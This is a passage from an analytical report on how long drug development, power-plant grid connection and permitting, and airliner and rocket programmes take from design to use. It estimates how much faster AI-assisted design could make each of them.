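Suppose that 2% of people on placebo have a fracture each year and that the trial follows 10,000 people. With the weaker drug, the two groups together have 170 fractures a year, so the trial needs nearly two years of follow-up. With the stronger drug, they have 150 a year, and the trial needs only seven months. The company could instead keep the two years of follow-up and recruit about 2,900 people rather than 9,700, which would also save recruiting time. On this point, Teslo separates the two variables too sharply. She mentions in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she doesn't regard this as a general solution.

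The saving has limits. If a good treatment already exists, the trial usually has to compare the new drug with that treatment instead of a placebo. If the existing treatment has already halved the fracture rate to 1%, a new drug that halves it again would need 14 months in the same trial instead of seven. The formula also ignores the time bone takes to respond to treatment. And a large benefit doesn't make rare harms easier to detect. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as one in 1,000.

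The historical record gives some support to both sides. The fastest of the 405 drugs that Brown and colleagues timed was osimertinib, for lung cancer, which took 984 days from first human test to approval. Elexacaftor, part of a combination treatment for cystic fibrosis, was second at 1,043 days. Its maker's earlier cystic fibrosis drugs had each taken more than 2,000 days, and Brown and colleagues attribute the improvement to experience and less uncertainty about what the regulator wanted. An experienced company with a good drug can therefore take less than half the usual time. But even the fastest drug in a decade took 2.7 years, well over Amodei's one year. Covid-19 vaccines were quicker, but they were developed in an emergency that removed many of the usual delays.

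Teslo also argues that AI systems would need data from human trials to design better drugs. Developers train most of these systems on data from cells and animals, which predict human responses poorly. Early trials are small and fairly quick, so fast progress is still possible, but the systems' predictions can improve only as fast as new human results arrive.

### Surrogate endpoints

A trial could measure patients' bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Bone density would then be a surrogate endpoint, an early marker that the regulator accepts in place of the outcome patients care about. Using a surrogate can shorten follow-up even when the drug's effect is modest, because the trial gets a measurement from every patient rather than depending on the few who have a fracture.

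Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, and the company must usually confirm the benefit afterwards. Brown and colleagues found that cancer drugs with accelerated approval spent about three years less in clinical development, after adjusting for other features of the programme. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 years. Part of the difference may come from the drugs themselves, because companies are more likely to seek accelerated approval when early results are striking.

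Sotorasib, a drug for a genetic subtype of lung cancer, took about 2.8 years from phase 1 to approval. According to Smith and colleagues, its developer, Amgen, expanded the first trial as soon as the drug showed signs of working, so there was no gap before phase 2. The FDA accepted tumour shrinkage as a surrogate endpoint, and about 36% of patients had a response. Amgen still had to run confirmatory trials after approval. Patients got the drug years earlier than usual, but with less certainty about how much it would help them.

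A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the final outcome well, and proving that takes trials that measured both. AI could search such data for promising markers. For bone density, though, finding the marker was easier than getting it accepted. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get the FDA to qualify it as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. The data were scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for a marker that competitors could use for free, and the regulatory process was slow and opaque. A science-only AI could have done the statistics in an afternoon, but someone would still have had to persuade the companies to share their data.

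### After approval

Approval lets a company sell a drug, but patients don't all get it at once. In the United States, nearly two-thirds of prescriptions for newly launched drugs go unfilled in the first year, according to the IQVIA Institute, and limited coverage persists for several years. This delay comes after doctors have decided to prescribe the drugs. The figure covers one country with an unusual insurance system, and it doesn't measure the delay in years. Even so, it qualifies Amodei's observation that medicines generally get used once they exist. He names polio as the most difficult case, with health workers still trying to eradicate it decades after the first vaccine.

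Any such delay lowers the share of time spent on early research. If a drug takes three years after approval to come into wide use, the 27% falls to 20%, and the 43% to 35%. Three years is only an assumption, and the true delay must differ greatly between a cancer drug with no rival and a new pill for blood pressure.

### Drugs missing from the records

Records of approved drugs leave out most of the drugs that companies work on. Only 8.5% of preclinical candidates reach the market, according to Sertkaya and Berger's figures. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate, with just 35.9% of the drugs that enter it going on to phase 3. Trial counts show a similar loss. Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, recorded 4,364 industry trials that finished or reached their main endpoint in 2025 and another 1,002 that companies terminated.

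Early research makes up a much larger share of the work when failed candidates are counted. For each drug that reaches the market, about 11.8 candidates start preclinical work, 8 enter phase 1, 4.8 enter phase 2 and 1.7 enter phase 3. If every candidate stays for the full length of each step it enters, together they spend about 837 months in development, 44% of it before human trials. For a single successful drug, the share on the same basis is 21%. Candidates can be developed in parallel, so these are months of work rather than calendar months.

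The records also leave out some delays for drugs that succeeded. The FDA data that Sertkaya and Berger used cover only the last round of review, so they understate the review time for any drug that the FDA first turned down. Brown and colleagues found that needing more than one round added 829 days to the review.

Studying only the fastest successes can also be misleading. Seven of the eight quick drugs that Smith and colleagues profile were for rare diseases, but in Brown and colleagues' comparison of fast and slow drugs, official rare-disease status was associated with 1.5 extra years of clinical development. Rare-disease trials need fewer patients, but those patients are hard to find, and researchers often know little about how the disease normally progresses.

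Some drugs don't exist because nobody tried to develop them. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development, and Teslo blames the size and cost of the trials. She cites a 2015 study of cancer research which estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment in it by 7% to 23%. The FDA usually accepts surrogate endpoints for blood cancers, but accepts them only about half the time for solid tumours. The same study found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. The cancers also differ in other ways, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap. If they explain part of it, long trials delay some treatments by discouraging companies from starting, and records of how long approved drugs took don't include that delay.

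## Power plants and grid connections: what permit and queue records show

A solar farm uses panels, inverters and transformers that factories already make, and gas plants and battery stations are also mostly standard equipment. Very little of their development time goes on invention, so these projects show how long the later stages take when the design already exists. A new kind of reactor designed by an AI would have to go through the same stages after its own testing.

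### How a plant joins the grid

In the United States, a developer who wants to connect a large plant must first join an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), a yearly survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes the usual steps. The developer submits a request with a deposit and proof that it controls the land. The operator's engineers then carry out impact studies, simulating the network with the new plant attached to find lines and transformers that it would overload. A further study specifies the upgrades needed and each project's share of the cost. A developer that accepts the cost signs an interconnection agreement. The grid company then builds the upgrades while the developer builds the plant, which starts commercial operation after tests.

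Grid connection studies often have to be redone because each one makes assumptions about which other plants will exist. Suppose three projects share a $60 million upgrade, at $20 million each. If one withdraws, engineers must work out whether the other two still need the whole upgrade. If they do, each now owes $30 million, and one may withdraw as well, which means another restudy. A cancelled power plant can therefore delay the plants around it, which a failed drug seldom does to a rival company's drug.

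The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most of the country's transmission grid, tried to end this cycle in July 2023 with Order 2023. Operators must now study projects in groups and give priority to those ready to build. The order also requires larger deposits from developers and sets penalties for developers who withdraw and operators who finish studies late.

### How long the queue takes

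The laboratory's newest figures run to the end of 2025. The American Public Power Association reports that projects that signed a connection agreement that year had typically waited well over three years since their request, and that plants that began operating had typically taken more than five. Rand and colleagues found that the median time from request to operation was 22 months for plants completed in 2008.

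These times describe a minority of projects. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% withdraw even after signing an agreement. Some developers never seriously planned to build and joined the queue because it was a cheap way to find out what a connection would cost. Others might have built their projects if the wait had been shorter, but the records can't show how many.

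*Queues Are Healing* (Interconnection.fyi, 2026) reports that the median wait from request to operation fell from 5.5 years in 2025 to 4.8 years in the first half of 2026. Interconnection.fyi, which supplies the laboratory's data, also found that projects withdrawn in 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025. It credits Order 2023 with leading developers to withdraw weak projects sooner, which is plausible. The order is less likely to explain the shorter wait among completed plants, because a plant that opened in early 2026 after 4.8 years would have applied in 2021, two years before the order.

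The regional mix of plants may explain more. The laboratory's median for 2024 was 55 months, or 4.6 years, but 55% of that year's sample came from Texas, where connections are fast. The median can therefore shift by several months when the share of plants from each region changes. Some published figures also measure different things. *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, from Enverus, which sells energy data, gives 4.9 years for 2025, but that is an average rather than a median, and it includes projects that had only started construction.

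### Texas and PJM

Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority. Under its operator's "connect and manage" approach, a new plant can connect without waiting for upgrades to the wider network. If the lines are full, the operator tells some plants to produce less. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region and part of the Midwest, follows the federal rules and makes new plants pay for the upgrades they require. Developers in both places buy much the same turbines, panels and batteries.

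Rand and colleagues found that connection requests made since 2010 took an average of 23 months to reach an agreement in Texas. Elsewhere, developers can request connections similar to those in Texas, without a guarantee that the grid can carry their power at busy times. Those requests took 35 months, compared with 36 months for a guaranteed connection. Dropping the guarantee therefore does little on its own to speed up approval. Texas must be about a year faster for some other reason, such as how the grid operator runs its studies or how much spare capacity its network has.

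Enverus reports a much larger gap between Texas and PJM, but some of it comes from the types of plant they connected.

| Average years in the queue, 2025 | Texas | PJM |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Solar | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Batteries | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Onshore wind | 4.7 | 13.7 |

The overall gap is 4.3 years, but for solar it is 1.7 years. Texas connected 65 battery projects in 2025, and 38% of them were small enough for a simpler procedure. Waits are still shorter in Texas for every technology in the table, so rules and local conditions can change the wait by a year or more for the same technology.

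PJM's figures also leave out some of the waiting. PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 and did not start again until 2026, so a developer who was ready to apply in 2023 waited three years that the figures don't count. *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026) reports that PJM's queue shrank from 424 gigawatts in 2023 to 31 in June 2026. Some of that drop came from removing requests rather than connecting plants. In May 2026 alone, PJM removed 353 old requests whose developers had not moved them into the new process, according to Interconnection.fyi. Developers who did move their requests had to apply again as new projects, and if the records date those projects from the second application, future medians will leave out the earlier wait.

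PJM says its new process will take two years to reach an agreement, but nobody can test that before 2028. The Texas queue grew from 245 to 421 gigawatts, and politicians have pressed the operator to audit it. With the quick connections, developers also risk being unable to sell all the power their plants can produce.

### After the agreement

Many projects get stuck after their studies are finished, which limits how much faster studies would help. Rand and colleagues found that the median time from agreement to operation rose from 11 months for plants completed in 2007 to 19 months in 2015 and 35 months in 2024. Solar plants completed in California since 2018 typically needed more than four years after signing. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to finding buyers for the power, getting permits and waiting for transmission lines.

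PJM had about 50 gigawatts of projects with signed agreements in May 2026, according to Embert (2026) in *Construction Metrics*. Just over half of that capacity was in engineering and procurement, 15% was on hold, and about a third was under construction, including plants already partly in service. PJM brought only three gigawatts into service in 2025. Caitlin Marquis, a managing director at Advanced Energy United, a trade association whose members want faster connections, called the delays after an agreement "both persistent and opaque" in the announcement of the group's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026).

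Late equipment is one cause of delay. When developers asked PJM to move a project milestone in 2025, they most often cited permitting (about 40 requests) and late equipment (about 30). Embert's chart labels these figures as percentages in the thousands, so they are presumably counts. In Texas, a state fund for new gas plants has reached less than half of its target, partly because of a turbine shortage, according to Enverus. Enverus expects smaller generating units to benefit until the shortage eases.

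Neither PJM nor Enverus gives the lead time for a turbine or a transformer in months, so their figures can't show how much of the 35 months is spent waiting for equipment. A shortage also adds waiting time beyond the time it takes to make the machine. A science-only AI might design a transformer that is easier to manufacture, but the manufacturer would still have to retool or expand its factory.

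### Environmental review

A project that needs federal land or a federal permit may need an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of its likely effects and the alternatives. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 of these statements. The council, part of the White House, measured the time from an agency's public notice that it was starting a review to the final statement. The median was 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 in 2019.

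Between 2010 and 2018, full environmental impact statements took a median of 3.5 years from notice to the agency's decision. A few very long reviews raised the average to 4.5 years, so the median better describes a typical full review. Most projects don't need a full statement, because about 99% of federal environmental reviews take a lighter form. At the Department of Transportation, the more demanding of these lighter reviews took an average of 9.6 months.

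The council could not remove pauses from its figures, because agencies don't consistently record them. A three-year review may contain only one year of work, with the other two spent waiting while the applicant rethought its plans. The figures also include land-use plans and new regulations, not just construction projects. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. That may well be true of most projects, but it is less convincing for those that cross hundreds of miles of public land.

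### SunZia, from plan to power

SunZia is a 550-mile transmission line that carries power from new wind farms in New Mexico to Arizona, and much of that power continues to California. The line and its wind farm became fully operational in June 2026. *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades* (Groom, 2026) dates the start of development to 2008, while Inside Climate News' *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Receives Final Federal Approval* traces the first plans to 2006. The project took about 17 years from the start of federal permitting in 2009.

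| Stage | Dates | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|
| First federal review | 2009 to January 2015 | 6 |
| From approval to the right to use federal land | January 2015 to September 2016 | 1.6 |
| Disputes over the route | September 2016 to March 2020 | 3.5 |
| Second federal review | March 2020 to May 2023 | 3.2 |
| Preparing to build | May to September 2023 | 0.3 |
| Construction and testing | September 2023 to June 2026 | 2.8 |

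Construction and testing took about a sixth of the time. Much of the rest went on a dispute with the military, which tests low-flying weapons at White Sands Missile Range, near the planned route. The Department of Defense conditionally accepted the route in 2011 but withdrew its support in 2012, according to *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, a timeline from the senator's office. (Heinrich, who represents New Mexico, supported the project and has an interest in stressing his role.) In 2014, after a technical study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the two sides agreed to bury five miles of the line. The federal government approved the project in January 2015.

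That agreement did not last, and the developer and the military resumed talks in late 2017. New Mexico's utility regulator dismissed the developer's application because it didn't specify the line's route precisely enough. In 2020, the developer applied to move part of the route, which led to the second review.

Part of this delay may have occurred because nobody had thought of a workable route. The first review had ruled out crossing a wildlife refuge because the deed to the land prohibited commercial uses. The Bureau of Land Management's *Record of Decision, SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* (2023) explains that nobody had considered running SunZia along the strips of land that two existing power lines already occupied. The bureau, which manages much of the federal land on the route, eventually approved that solution. An AI searching for routes might have suggested it years earlier.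 But the owners of the existing lines would still have had to agree to rebuild them, and another new line, built in the meantime, had made the northern route more attractive.

The second review also shows how much the starting point matters. The developer applied in March 2020, but the bureau didn't publish its notice until June 2021. The bureau finished the statement in February 2023 and made its decision in May. By the council's method, the review took 20 months, but the developer waited 38 months from application to decision. The developer caused some of that wait by revising its application twice.

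During the second review, the developer switched the line from alternating to direct current, so engineers had to study its effect on the western grid again. The restudy took nearly 11 months, from July 2022 to May 2023, according to SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026). It ended six days after the bureau's decision and almost four months before the groundbreaking. It therefore added little or nothing to the total time, and an AI that did the work instantly would hardly have made the line open sooner.

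Lawsuits can lengthen projects further, although the one against SunZia probably didn't. Two tribes and two conservation groups challenged the bureau's approval. A judge dismissed the case in April 2024, according to *Update on the Ninth Circuit Hearing* (2025) by Archaeology Southwest, one of the plaintiffs. ICT's *Appeals court revives challenge to $10B SunZia energy transmission project* reports that an appeals court revived the case in May 2025, after the developer had finished building in the disputed valley. The developer had built there without knowing whether its approval would survive.

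Faster reviews might lead to more lawsuits. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, found that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face a legal challenge. Agencies that spent longer on their documents also tended to win more often in court. These are correlations, and the Forest Service may deal with more controversial projects. But if longer preparation does prevent defeats, some of the time saved by a shorter review would be lost in court.

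### Dividing up the time

The records allow only a rough estimate of how a typical plant's time divides before and after the agreement. The median total for 2024 was 55 months and the median time after the agreement was 35 months, which leaves about 20 months before it. The two medians come from different samples, so this estimate could easily be off by several months, but it is close to the 23-month average for Texas, which supplied most of the plants in the total.

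| Kind of time | Typical plant completed in 2024 | SunZia, from 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering study and waiting for it | About 20 months | Nearly 11 months, alongside permitting |
| Permission and negotiation | Part of the remaining 35 months | More than 14 years |
| Manufacture and construction | Part of the remaining 35 months | 2.8 years, including testing |

The records don't show how much of the 20 months engineers spent on calculations, but the waits for plants of different sizes give a clue. Rand and colleagues found that plants of 5 to 20 megawatts took a median of 18 months to reach an agreement, while larger ones took about 30. Above 20 megawatts, the wait hardly changed with size, even for plants of more than 200. Federal rules set a separate procedure for plants above 20 megawatts, so the jump probably reflects procedure more than engineering difficulty.

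A science-only AI could help most with the studies, and grid operators are already automating some of them. If AI eliminated the 20-month study period, a typical project would take 35 months instead of 55, making it 1.57 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if part of the 20 months is spent waiting for other developers to decide, or if the developer needs that time anyway to get permits and find a buyer.

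The 35 months after the agreement are harder to divide because the records give only the start and end dates. The median was 11 months for plants completed in 2007, which suggests that manufacture and construction alone need not take nearly three years, but today's plants are larger. Both dates are available for only 1,161 projects, about a quarter of the operating plants in the laboratory's data. PJM, one of the country's slowest grids, is missing agreement dates for 85% of its projects, so the split between time before and after the agreement is least reliable there.

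## Aircraft and rockets: programme records and two ways of engineering

Airliner programmes show more clearly than drugs or power plants how much of the time from design to impact goes on design. Unlike a solar farm, which reuses a finished design, a new airliner needs its own, and manufacturers announce most of the programme's dates.

An airliner programme begins with a concept that the manufacturer discusses with airlines. If enough are interested, it launches the programme, usually with a large first order. Engineers then specify every part while the manufacturer and its suppliers prepare their factories. Some of the first aircraft fly with test equipment instead of seats, while others are used only for ground tests. Engineers load one of these to show that it can withstand one and a half times the greatest force it should ever meet. The regulator certifies the design once the manufacturer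 has shown that it meets the safety rules. Airlines can then put the aircraft into service, the manufacturer raises output, and the new type gradually replaces older ones.

### The Boeing 787

Boeing announced the 787, a long-range airliner, in January 2003. According to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2011), it was the first large, mostly composite airliner to go through certification, and the safety standards were often based on how metal aircraft perform.

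| Stage | Dates | Years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | January 2003 to April 2004 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Detailed design, tooling and first assembly | April 2004 to July 2007 | 3.2 | 37% |
| Roll-out to first flight | July 2007 to December 2009 | 2.4 | 28% |
| Flight tests and certification | December 2009 to August 2011 | 1.7 | 19% |
| Certification to airline service | August to October 2011 | 0.2 | 2% |
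| Total | | 8.7 | 100% |

Concept and detailed design take up about half of the total time. That figure overstates design's share, because Boeing and its suppliers were also equipping factories and making parts in those years.

The 2.4 years after the roll-out are harder to classify, because they include a wing problem that a better designer might have prevented and a strike that no designer could have. The aircraft that Boeing showed the public in July 2007 lacked its major operating systems. Boeing was short of fasteners, suppliers had delivered unfinished sections, and the strike stopped work for about two months in 2008. In 2009, a ground test exposed a weakness where the wings join the body, and reinforcing the joint delayed the first flight by about six months.

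Boeing delivered three 787s in 2011, 46 in 2012, 65 in 2013 and more than 100 in 2014. If the count runs to the end of 2014 to include this increase, concept and detailed design make up 37% of the time.

Replacing a fleet takes much longer. The first 777, an older long-range Boeing model, flew from 1994 to 2018. If a typical airliner lasts 25 years, airlines replace about 4% of their aircraft each year. Even if every new aircraft were of the new type, that type would take more than 12 years to make up half the fleet. Adding those years to the 787's 8.7 years would reduce the share spent on concept and detailed design to about a fifth.

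### The 777X

In November 2013, Boeing launched the 777X, a larger version of the 777 with new engines and folding composite wings, and planned to deliver the first one in 2020. Boeing (2026) reported in late October that the 777-9, the first model in the family, was still in certification flight tests, with the first delivery planned for 2027. Soon afterwards, Boeing warned Lufthansa, the launch customer, that its first aircraft would arrive in the second quarter of 2027 instead of the first, and that even this date was not guaranteed (*Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются*, 2026). Emirates doesn't expect its first ones until the end of 2027 (Flightlevel, *Emirates verwacht eerste B777-9 pas eind 2027*, 2026).

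The table counts all three airliners from programme launch and assumes that Lufthansa gets its first 777-9 in May 2027.

| Years | 777 | 787 | 777-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to first flight | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| First flight to use by an airline | 1.0 | 1.9 | 7.3 (planned) |
| Total | 4.6 | 7.5 | 13.5 (planned) |
| Share before first flight | 79% | 75% | 46% |

The 777-9 took slightly longer than the 787 to reach its first flight, but it will have taken almost four times as long to go from first flight to delivery to an airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, did not let certification flights begin until July 2024, four and a half years after the first flight. A month later, Boeing found broken parts in the structure that attaches the engines to the wings and stopped flying the aircraft for about five months. The pandemic also gave airlines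 less reason to hurry.

The latest problem is a seal in the engine. Boeing can't finish the tests for long flights far from an alternative airport until the FAA approves a modified seal. The engine's maker, GE Aerospace, doesn't expect this to prevent deliveries in 2027, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* (2026). GE has an interest in saying so, but its forecast covers the whole year, so Lufthansa's delivery could slip by months without proving it wrong.

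Some of the remaining tests require particular places or weather. In early November 2026, one 777-9 was taking off and landing at a Bolivian airport 3,104 metres above sea level, where thin air reduces thrust and lift, while another was in Iceland for crosswind tests (VietnamPlus, *Boeing thử nghiệm máy bay hai động cơ lớn nhất thế giới*). An AI might choose the test points well, but the crew would still have to wait for suitable winds.

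An aircraft can spend years in certification without flying much. The 737 MAX 10 is a stretched version of an existing airliner. Boeing announced it in 2017 and planned to have it in service by 2020, but the FAA certified it only in October 2026, after more than 2,000 hours of test flights (American Machinist, *FAA Approves 737 MAX-10 Deliveries*, 2026). It first flew in June 2021, so it averaged about seven hours of test flying a week.

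Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026) attributes the delay in certification to stricter requirements after two crashes of a smaller model killed 346 people, and to a fault in the engines' anti-ice system. The FAA also required changes to the flight controls. A science-only AI could have helped find and fix the technical faults. But much of the extra scrutiny came from lost trust in the manufacturer, and better calculations would restore that trust slowly, if at all.

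Airlines also have to wait after certification. The MAX 10's 1,555 orders are about 31% of Boeing's outstanding 737 orders, which implies a total of roughly 5,000. Boeing is trying to raise 737 output from 42 a month to 47, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Won’t Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says* (2026). At 47 a month, it would need about nine years to build all 5,000.

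### Weapon programmes

Military programmes take about as long as the slower airliners. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major American programmes. Of these, 43 have reached initial operational capability, which means that some units have the new system and can operate and maintain it. Those 43 took an average of 132 months from programme start to reach that point. Another 17 are expected to take an average of 149 months. The other 15 have no date or a classified one.

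The average will probably rise. Two programmes officially delayed this milestone by more than a year in the latest assessment, but eight more delayed the tests or production decisions that lead up to it. The average also excludes research done before a programme formally starts, and the period it measures ends well before most units have the weapon.

GAO lists immature technology, software faults and poor test results among the causes of delay. It also blames a linear approach in which the Department of Defense fixes requirements years in advance and then measures progress against them. The department's faster route is supposed to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. GAO contrasts these with the F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years.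 That speed is less impressive because the F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972.

Many of these causes are technical, so a science-only AI might save more time here than it could on a transmission line. But GAO doesn't say how many months each cause added, and several often affect the same programme. A new control system for GPS satellites had been in development for 13 years and had cost more than $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the system's developers were not acting on feedback from users, and the list of unresolved problems kept growing. An AI with no model of people could have corrected software faults, but it would have struggled to work out what the operators needed.

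GAO wants the department to work in iterative cycles instead. Designers would let requirements change as they learned what worked, and would first deliver a minimum viable product, a basic version that is already useful. GAO based this advice on a study of 14 leading companies, chosen partly for their commercial success and reputation for innovation. This selection left out companies that iterated and went bankrupt, so the sample can't show how often the method fails.

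### Settling the design or flying early

Engineers disagree about how much to learn from calculation and how much from flight. In analysis-first engineering, they settle the design by calculation, check it in ground tests and build a few expensive vehicles that are meant to work the first time. In build-and-test engineering, they fly cheap early versions and use the failures to find problems that the calculations did not predict. Real programmes mix the two. For instance, the iteration that GAO recommends happens partly in computer models.

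SpaceX, a private rocket company founded in 2002, is the best-known example of build-and-test engineering. The usual example of analysis-first engineering is NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), a rocket for sending astronauts towards the Moon.

| | Falcon 1 | Falcon 9 | Starship | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2002 | 2005 | 2016 (public announcement) | 2010 |
| First launch | March 2006 | June 2010 | April 2023 | November 2022 |
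| First orbital success | September 2008 | June 2010 | None by end of 2025 | November 2022 |
| Launches by end of 2025 | 5 | Over 500 | 11 | 1 |
| Failures | First 3 launches | 3 main payloads lost, one on the launch pad | Upper stage lost early on 6 flights | None |
| Approximate development cost | $90 million | $300 million (first version) | $5 billion by end of 2023 | $24 billion by first launch |
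| Status at end of 2025 | Retired | Routine use | Test flights | First crewed flight planned for 2026 |

The first three flights of Falcon 1, a small rocket, each failed because of a different fault. A corroded nut caused a fuel leak and fire on the first flight. On the second, fuel sloshing in the upper stage made the rocket lose control. On the third, a new engine kept producing a little thrust after shutdown, and the lower stage hit the upper one. Engineers had missed this thrust on the test stand because it was too weak to notice at sea level. They lengthened the pause before the stages separated, and the fourth rocket reached orbit eight weeks after the third flight.

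Falcon 9, a much larger rocket, reached orbit on its first attempt. SpaceX had already flown a version of its engine on Falcon 1 and had tested the new rocket extensively on the ground. The company then kept changing the design while launching paying customers' satellites. It crashed several boosters before landing one in December 2015, but each had already finished its part of a paid launch, so a failed landing cost little more than throwing the booster away, as other companies did.

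Starship is larger still, and SpaceX wants to reuse all of it. The company flew short hops in 2019 and launched five prototype upper stages to high altitude between December 2020 and May 2021. It lost the first four and landed the fifth. Full-size flights began in 2023. SpaceX lost the upper stage on three consecutive flights in early 2025, but on the last two flights of that year it reached its planned splashdown. By then, Starship had released dummy satellites but had not put a working one into orbit.

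Congress ordered NASA to develop SLS in October 2010 and wanted it ready by the end of 2016. NASA reused engines from the Space Shuttle and tested the new parts heavily on the ground, including one tank that engineers loaded until it burst. In 2021, it fired the engines of the first flight rocket on a test stand. The first firing stopped after about a minute instead of the planned eight, and NASA repeated it two months later. SLS launched six years late, but its first flight succeeded and sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon.

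In 2011, NASA checked SpaceX's figures for its two Falcon rockets and then used its own cost model to estimate what Falcon 9 would have cost under traditional methods. The estimate was nearly $4 billion, while the actual cost was $300 million. The estimate for a more commercial approach was $1.7 billion, still more than five times the actual cost. But a cheaper programme is not necessarily faster, and the model did not compare how long each approach would take.

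### When fast iteration works

A programme can afford to learn from failures only if its vehicles are cheap. In 2020, NASA ordered new SLS engines for about $100 million each, more than it cost to develop Falcon 1, and every SLS launch discards four of them. No agency could afford to crash several such rockets to find their faults. The Soviet Union tried something close to this with the N1, its Moon rocket of the 1960s, and never fired the complete first stage on a test stand before launch. All four flights failed between 1969 and 1972, and the government abandoned the rocket.

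A failure must also do little harm to anyone else. SpaceX launched Falcon 1 from a remote Pacific island, and nobody has flown on Starship. Even so, debris from the January 2025 Starship flight fell near the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to change course.

The pace of test flights depends on having the next vehicle ready and permission to fly it. The five high-altitude prototypes flew within five months because SpaceX was building several at once. After the first full-size Starship wrecked its launch pad in April 2023, the next one did not fly for seven months. SpaceX had to rebuild the pad, and the FAA's investigation identified 63 corrective actions. In 2024, SpaceX said its fifth full-size Starship was ready in early August, but the FAA did not license the flight until 12 October, so for two months even a faster designer would have had no new flight data to learn from.

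### Passengers and crews

Manufacturers of passenger aircraft can't rely on flight failures, and their safety targets are too strict to verify by flying alone. Regulators generally want a catastrophic system failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure.

The original 777 had more than 7,000 hours of flight tests. Its certification took four years and involved 6,500 Boeing employees, nine aircraft and 4,900 test flights, according to *Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes*, a presentation by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Three billion hours is more than 400,000 times as much flying, so Boeing had to rely on analysis and component tests for the rest of the evidence. Most of the four years overlapped with the design work, since only ten months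 passed between the aircraft's first flight and its certification.

Analysis can miss faults too. In January 2013, with about 50 aircraft delivered, authorities grounded every 787 for three months because of battery problems that 20 months of flight tests had failed to prevent. The FAA and Boeing then reviewed the design together, and Boeing (2014) said the findings validated the aircraft's integrity. The findings are less reassuring because Boeing supplied seven of the 13 reviewers, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Boeing 787-8 Gets Safety OK From FAA* (2014). In effect, airlines completed the testing with passengers on board, which certification is supposed to avoid.

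### What a better designer would change

In an analysis-first programme, a faster designer shortens the years before the first flight. If AI had reduced the 787's concept and detailed design stages to nothing, the programme would have taken 4.3 years instead of 8.7. The real gain would have been smaller, because Boeing would still have needed most or all of those years to build factories and make parts.

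A more accurate designer could save nearly as much time without working any faster. If the 777-9 had gone from first flight to airline service in 1.9 years, as the 787 did, the programme would have taken 8.1 years instead of 13.5, a speed-up of 1.67. This is also an upper limit, because the pandemic and stricter regulation caused part of the difference. But the faults in the engine and its attachments were design problems, and each one stopped test flights that the crews were ready to make.

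Under build-and-test, the same accuracy would reduce the number of failed flights. Falcon 1 took about four years to reach its first launch and another two and a half to reach orbit. If the first rocket had worked, it would have reached orbit about 1.6 times as fast. Much of the saving would come from predicting the corroded nut and the sloshing fuel, because those two failures took 28 months to overcome, while the third took eight weeks. An AI could also save time after a failure by finding the cause in the flight data sooner or by designing a prototype that workers could build in fewer steps.

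AI could also change which method makes sense. If it predicted flight well enough, companies would have less reason to crash prototypes, even cheap ones. If it made prototypes much cheaper but could not predict their faults, more companies would copy SpaceX. In both cases companies would still have to convince the FAA, and those using build-and-test would have to do so again after every serious accident.

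### Why the record can't settle which is faster

SpaceX needed about six and a half years to reach orbit with Falcon 1 and five with Falcon 9, while SLS took 12. Starship had not put a working satellite in orbit nine years after its announcement. These times alone don't show that build-and-test is faster, because the rockets had different purposes. Falcon 1 could carry only a few hundred kilograms, whereas SLS had to carry people beyond Earth orbit. Starship is meant to be fully reusable, which no orbital rocket has yet been.

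SLS was also slow for reasons that have little to do with analysis. Congress told NASA to use existing Shuttle contracts and parts where practicable, and funded the work through yearly budgets that did not vary with the needs of development. NASA could have finished sooner with the same engineering method and different contractors. SpaceX came close to bankruptcy before Falcon 1's fourth launch. If that launch had also failed, people might now cite the company as evidence that engineers should do more analysis.

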